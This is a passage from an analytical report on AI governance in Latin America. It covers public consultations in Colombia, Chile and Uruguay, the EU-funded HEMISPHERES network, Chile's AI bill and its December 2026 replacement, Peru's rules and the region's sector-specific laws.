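Colombia's earlier Ethical Framework, a set of principles for AI in the public sector, shows that an open process can still have narrow participation. The government invited comments on the first version by email in August 2020. Hernández and colleagues count 31 participants, of whom 45% came from the private sector and 13% from civil society. Elsewhere in the evaluation they count only 13 participants, apparently on a different basis. Companies sent almost half of the 309 comments. The government also held invitation-only discussion meetings.

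Colombia's draft was available in Spanish and English but not in any of the country's indigenous languages, and people couldn't search it because it was an image file. Informants thought most of the comments came from Bogotá and Medellín. The government published a reply to every comment, which Chile had not done, but many of the replies said only that some other body might consider the point later.

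The evaluation places Chile and Colombia, along with Brazil and Uruguay, at "consultation", the third of seven levels on a scale that runs from contributing to a ready-made project up to controlling decisions and resources. At that level people can give their views, but officials decide and don't have to use what they hear.

The study's judgements about satisfaction and influence come from only three informants in each country. The organisation behind the study campaigns on these issues, and the acknowledgements list one of its staff among the Chilean contributors. The study's account of deadlines, channels and published replies is easier to check than its account of how people felt, and deserves more weight.

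In Uruguay, six organisations sent just 20 comments on the strategy for AI in government, and the government told them whether it had accepted each comment and, if not, why. The Uruguayan informants were largely satisfied and could see their contributions in the final text. Answering 20 comments is much easier than answering thousands, and six organisations can't speak for a country. Still, people who took part in Chile's far larger consultation had less idea of what they had achieved.

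Even a well-run consultation has limits. It comes too late if officials have already settled the main questions, as informants in Colombia complained. An online form misses people without internet access, even though an AI system's decisions may affect them. Comments on a draft also don't give a government new power over the foreign companies that own the infrastructure, or give people harmed by an algorithm a right of appeal, because both require laws, money and regulators.

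People can describe problems with AI systems without understanding how they work, as when a farmer finds an app's advice useless or a student receives an unfair grade. Defenders of the governments can reasonably reply that the pandemic ruled out many in-person meetings, as Hernández and colleagues acknowledge, and that few people knew much about AI in 2020. Informants in Uruguay said that the subject barely interested the public. The Mission's teaching platform was one response to that problem.

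Delay is a more serious worry, especially for those who think the region already debates regulation too much. Unrest and the pandemic delayed Chile's policy by 18 months, but the ministry used part of that time to consult people. The small trials that the Mission prefers are another way to limit the harm from delay, since a government can learn from users while it is still deciding on a national programme.

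Complaints about participation in AI policymaking have continued. Derechos Digitales (2025) found that debates on AI rules were moving quickly, with agendas and timetables that were not always clear, and generally did not adequately include civil society or Latin American countries. *De la Red a los algoritmos*, a study of Brazil, Chile and Colombia, describes similar processes, in which governments and companies dominate and participants cannot trace what happens to their comments. It proposes learning from internet governance, where governments, companies, engineers and civil society groups have worked together for more than two decades. It also describes this model as imperfect and says it could be risky to transfer to AI. Many internet governance forums cannot make binding rules, which makes it easier to include everyone.

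## European rules and regional alternatives, 2024 to 2026

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, when Chile's Congress already had a bill modelled on it. HEMISPHERES, the network Brossi now belongs to, started that November, according to Universidad Católica del Uruguay's *Hemispheres Digital. Connecting Europe and Latin America and the Caribbean*. It has thirteen member institutions and three years of EU funding through Erasmus+, the EU's education programme. Pablo Gómez Ayerbe, apparently first author on the Colombian Mission's recommendations, coordinates the network from the Technical University of Munich (TUM).

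### What HEMISPHERES proposes

TUM's *HEMISPHERES*, the network's description of its plans, begins by saying that Latin American governments are short of money and regulatory capacity, so they often adopt foreign models whole and end up with policies that fit badly and that they enforce weakly. This is close to Brossi's objection to imported frameworks, but the description gives no example of a country where it happened. The reasoning also has a gap, because a country without enough regulators will struggle to enforce a law of its own too, and has to write that law first.

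In September 2025 the network published *Inverting the Brussels Effect*, a policy brief on what Europe could learn in return. Gómez Ayerbe's announcement of the brief, *HEMISPHERES*, highlights Uruguay's Plan Ceibal, which gives schoolchildren laptops and internet access, and regulatory sandboxes in Brazil and Colombia. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a regulator tests a new technology or rule before general use.

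The brief contrasts the EU's comprehensive, top-down rules with more pragmatic Latin American ones, according to UIC Barcelona's *The European project HEMISPHERES focuses on public policies and regulation* (2025). It credits initiatives in Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Argentina with putting inclusion and communities first, but accepts that the region still learns from Europe's stronger institutions. It proposes a "sandbox federation" in which the two regions would experiment and learn from each other. It also proposes an approach to young people's online safety that goes beyond restrictions.

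The examples only partly support the title. Plan Ceibal is a digital inclusion programme worth studying, but it doesn't regulate AI. Sandboxes came from outside the region. British financial regulators made them popular, and the AI Act requires EU member states to set them up. Europe might still learn from Latin America how to run one cheaply. A federation could also help the poorest regulators most. If Colombia and Spain tested the same tutoring software in schools and published the results, Honduras could use those results without paying for its own trial.

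The network's *Policy Innovation Blueprint* of June 2026 is more practical. It proposes a "Centre of Centres", a permanent network of universities, research centres and policy laboratories in both regions, according to UIC Barcelona's *A HEMISPHERES project report proposes a federal network for digital governance* (2026). The network would have three priorities:

- making it visible how governments carry out their rules on AI, data and platforms, which is hard to establish at present;
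- collecting comparable evidence that no country could produce alone;
- giving young people, smaller companies and under-represented groups more of a part in decisions.

Ana María Castillo, who co-wrote the blueprint, told the university, "We should not wait until regulations are in place before involving those affected." Earlier consultation would address the complaint from Colombia that officials consulted people only after settling the main questions. But a university network can only advise a ministry to consult earlier, and this one depends on project funding that runs out after three years. The blueprint calls for a permanent arrangement for that reason.

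### Brossi's part in it

Neither publication can safely be attributed to Brossi. Gómez Ayerbe thanks Armando Guio for contributing to the brief but does not mention Brossi. UIC Barcelona names only one of the blueprint's authors, Castillo, who seems to be the Castillo who wrote with Brossi about students and AI in 2022. The blueprint's call for early involvement resembles what they wrote then, but her views are not evidence of his.

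His role in the network's second forum, held in Rio de Janeiro in June 2026, is better documented. ITS Rio, a technology research institute in the city, published a programme that lists him as the representative of the youth and media group. He had five minutes to respond to a talk by Urs Gasser on the inverted Brussels effect. He was also on a panel about what the EU can learn from Latin America and the Caribbean on AI, which was to cover algorithmic accountability, AI in public services and platform liability in places with a lot of informal work. He therefore took a public part in this debate, but the programme doesn't show what positions he took.

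Brossi seems to have made no published statement in 2025 or 2026 on Chile's AI bill or on which kind of law the region should adopt, though the Berkman Klein Center lists platform governance and participatory methods among his interests.

Gasser was also a member of the Colombian Mission. Because so many of the same people worked on both, agreement between the Mission's recommendations and the HEMISPHERES publications is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

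### Chile's bill

Chile is a useful test of the argument for regional rules because it scores highest in the region's AI index and its government tried to adapt a European law. A group of deputies proposed a first bill in 2023, based on the EU's rules. President Gabriel Boric's government sent Congress its own bill on 7 May 2024 (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República*, 2024), and Congress merged the two.

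Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024) lists the sources of the government's bill as European rules, UNESCO and OECD principles, the work of committees in both houses of Congress, and advice from an AI council. Those consulted were mostly people who already knew the subject. The lower house had heard from about 100 experts on the first bill, and the Senate had set up working groups with more than 100 specialists.

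Supporters also made a regional case for it. The June 2025 presentation *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* warned that Chile and its neighbours depended on a few companies and countries for cloud services, chips and large models. Brossi and Dodds had started from a similar concern in 2019. The presentation also argued that Chile should align itself with international standards, so people who worry about relying on foreign technology can still be open to foreign law.

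The bill sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, as the EU does. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* reports that the bill would ban social scoring, harmful manipulation of behaviour and, with narrow exceptions, real-time biometric identification in public places. Systems used in education, employment, health and public order would face stricter duties. A new supervisory body would audit high-risk systems and impose fines.

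The maximum fine under the Chilean bill is 20,000 monthly tax units, about US$1.4 million at December 2026 rates. The EU's maximum for a banned practice is much higher, at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with a lower maximum for small companies. A fine of US$1.4 million could close a Chilean start-up but would have little effect on a global platform. The fines are therefore a weak part of the bill if its aim is to influence the companies that own the infrastructure.

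*Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe* (Gutiérrez and Hurtado, 2026) summarises two other problems that Danielle Zaror of the University of Chile raised at a seminar in July 2026. The bill uses the OECD's definition of AI, which technical experts find too broad and vague. It also leaves compensation for harm to the general rules of the Civil Code, which overlap with special rules on, for example, harm caused by the state or by road traffic. Zaror sees this as an example of what can go wrong when a country adopts foreign rules without weighing their local effects.

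Borrowing may not have caused the liability problem, because the Civil Code is Chile's own and a purely Chilean draft could have included the same clause. In *Ley de inteligencia artificial*, Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara (2025), of the Catholic University of Chile, also criticise the bill's design. They start from Europe's experience with its own rules, which is a better use of foreign law than copying its text.

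### What a regulator would need

A 2022 Chilean law lets labour inspectors examine the algorithms of delivery and transport apps when someone files a complaint. Gutiérrez and Hurtado report that Zaror knew of no such inspection by July 2026. The couriers whom Brossi and his colleagues interviewed had complained of the kind of ranking that inspectors can now examine. There may have been inspections that Zaror hadn't heard about, which would support the blueprint's point that it is hard to find out how rules work in practice.

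Beyond the law itself, an AI supervisor would need staff who can test a system as well as read the company's paperwork, a budget that survives a change of government, and agreed boundaries with the authorities that already cover work, consumers, data and finance. If a school's grading software treated pupils unfairly, an education official, a data protection official and the AI supervisor might all have some claim to the case, and each might leave it to the others.

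Europe has had trouble with this stage too. Many of the AI Act's duties rely on detailed technical standards, and Gutiérrez and Hurtado point out that the duties have been postponed partly because those standards were late. A country that copies the law therefore takes on some duties whose standards are still unfinished.

### A different bill in December 2026

Chile's AI bill was already in the Senate when President José Antonio Kast's government took office. According to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026), the new science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the bill "incongruous" and too focused on risks and prohibitions in August 2026, and said the government was looking to the United States and Singapore. By October she was planning a more flexible text without risk categories, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA*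 (2026). Lincolao also rejected the idea that a country must choose between innovation and safety.

Corvalán (2026) reported in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* that experts had warned it would be hard to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected. Within the government, the finance ministry, the president's advisers and the ministry that handles relations with Congress also had doubts about the draft, including about the cost of a proposed tax break for technology companies, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026).

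In November the Senate's science committee stopped waiting for the government's text and unanimously approved the existing bill in principle, which cleared it for a vote by the full Senate. The government filed its replacement on 4 December. Olmos and Rivera (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*, describe a framework law that would let people develop and use AI without prior authorisation. It concentrates on the state's own use of AI and leaves penalties to existing general and sector-specific laws. It also leaves for later debate tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works, the question that limited Latam-GPT's training data.

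The replacement is less European, but that doesn't make it more regional, because the minister's models were also foreign. Lighter American or Singaporean rules can suit Chile as badly as heavier European ones. The replacement's one practical advantage is that Chile wouldn't have to build a new regulator. But it would depend on existing authorities, including labour inspectors who don't seem to have used the powers they have.

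*Chile y OpenAI ante el desafío de regular la inteligencia artificial* (2026), a column in the Chilean outlet El Mostrador, had described the gap two weeks earlier. Chile has rules on administration, data and cybersecurity, but no common duty to evaluate and audit high-risk systems, or to tell people when such a system has influenced a public decision. A student who doesn't know that an algorithm influenced a decision can hardly challenge its role.

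A separate bill, modeled on Australia's law, would restrict minors' use of social media, and Gutiérrez and Hurtado find broad political support in Chile for protecting minors. The HEMISPHERES brief called for going beyond such restrictions. Brossi and his co-authors said adults should hear from young people before making decisions of this kind.

### The case for borrowing

Borrowing European rules can still benefit a small country through both trade and expertise. European lawyers, engineers and companies spent years debating the AI Act, and a ministry with three specialists can't repeat that work.

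Gutiérrez and Hurtado counted 716 laws, rules and proposals on AI in 23 Latin American countries and territories by July 2026. More than 80% of them were begun since 2023, and 212 were in Brazil. Gutiérrez doubts that legislators can seriously discuss so many proposals at once. A tested foreign text might at least save them some drafting.

The savings are smaller than they appear, though, because enforcing a law usually costs more than writing it. The trade benefit also goes mainly to exporters. A company that sells crop advice only to Colombian farmers gains little from following European rules. Those farmers may also need protections that European drafters didn't consider, such as advice in an indigenous language.

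### One region, many rules

Separate national laws have drawbacks of their own. A company working in Santiago, Lima and Bogotá might face three definitions of AI and three sets of paperwork, which a large firm can handle more easily than a small one. Fragmentation also weakens the region's bargaining power. The University of Navarra's *El 'Efecto Bruselas' y América Latina* (2025) points out that Latin America's market is big enough to influence rules, but slow progress on integration makes this unlikely. Levy Daniel's case for regional cooperation and the proposed federation of sandboxes are both partly responses to this.

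But a common law would have to suit very different countries. Even neighbours such as Peru and Chile have taken different approaches. Peru passed a short AI law in 2023, added detailed regulations in 2025 and approved a national strategy only in April 2026. Chile wrote its strategy first and still has no general AI law.

| | Chile's 2024 bill | Chile's December 2026 text | Peru's 2025 regulations |
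|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Four | None, under the minister's October plan | Three |
| Companies | Duties increase with risk | No prior authorisation | Impact assessments voluntary, even for high-risk systems |
| Enforcement | New body that can audit and fine | Existing general and sector-specific laws | Several authorities; the lead office cannot penalise companies |

Peru's regulations simplify the European model and impose stricter duties on public bodies than on companies. That may be sensible for a state with few inspectors, but it could also mean that compulsory impact assessments protect pupils in public schools and not those in private schools. The regulations also provide for a sandbox, which Peru had not developed by August 2026.

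For countries this different, sharing evidence, trials and trained people seems more realistic than sharing a single law. This is roughly what HEMISPHERES proposes. It would help a regulator in Lima avoid repeating a mistake made in Santiago, though it wouldn't give companies a single set of rules.

### Lighter rules and deeper objections

Some critics of European AI rules want less regulation, while others want to change who holds power over AI. Their criticisms of the EU can sound alike, but they would disagree about almost everything else.

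The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose supporters include large technology companies, opposes the Brussels effect and argues that European digital rules hold back innovation. *An Enabling Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Levy Yeyati, 2025), from the Inter-American Development Bank, proposes rules meant to enable the use of AI in the region. Regulation is a particular concern for small firms, because documentation and audits cost a company of ten people proportionally far more than a company of ten thousand. Small companies in the region already lag well behind large ones in using AI.

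A company's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do. A firm with ten employees can sell software that rejects thousands of job applicants. A government could give small firms free templates and cheap testing, and keep fines proportionate, instead of exempting them.

Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers* (2025) is more optimistic about what the region can do for itself. It calls Latin America a "natural sandbox" for inclusive AI governance because the region has fewer old systems to replace and a strong tradition of regulation based on social rights. That tradition is an asset, but the metaphor is less fitting because people in a sandbox are part of an experiment and should be asked for their consent first.

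Decolonial critics see a longer pattern in which the region supplies data, labour and customers while others own the technology and set the terms. They think a better European law would leave most of this in place. *The Digital Foreign Policies of the US, the PRC and the EU* partly supports this view, finding that all three powers use their digital policies in the region to promote their own rules and companies. The EU also funds HEMISPHERES. This doesn't discredit the network's work, but readers should know that the EU has an interest in how Latin America regulates technology.

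This critique explains more than ITIF's does about why the couriers and farmers in earlier studies had so little say, but it is harder to turn into legislation. A country that rejected every foreign standard would still need foreign chips and cloud services, and it would have lost a tool for dealing with the companies that sell them.

Latam-GPT is meant to reduce the dependence through data. More than 50 institutions developed the model, according to RedCLARA's *Álvaro Soto, CENIA* (2025), and it launched in February 2026. Deslandes reports that Boric, then president, called it "strategic and urgent" for Latin America to take part in developing AI. The model follows the same reasoning as the Mission's advice to train systems on Colombian vocabulary, and it might well handle local speech and history better than a model trained mostly on English. But training on local data leaves open who pays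 for the computing and what a person can do when the model gets something wrong.

### Smaller laws

Many of the region's governments are addressing AI one area at a time rather than choosing between a European law and a home-made one. Of the 716 texts that Gutiérrez and Hurtado counted, 268 deal with AI in a particular area, such as crime or employment, and only 109 are general AI laws or proposals. They argue that narrow reforms pass and take effect more easily. In July 2026, for example, a separate Chilean bill on deepfakes won 128 votes in the lower house, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026), while the general bill was still in the Senate.

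Narrow laws can miss problems that cut across several areas, and laws against deepfakes of well-known people may attract more votes than laws against unfair treatment of the poor. But in one encouraging example from Chile, the country's transparency council supported a survey of the algorithms used by public bodies. The survey found that some agencies were allocating social benefits by algorithm without the recipients' knowledge, and that people had no way to contest the results. According to Gutiérrez and Hurtado, the survey led to ways for people to appeal and to ask for an explanation. These changes didn't require choosing a European or a Latin American model first, because officials had examined what their own agencies were doing.
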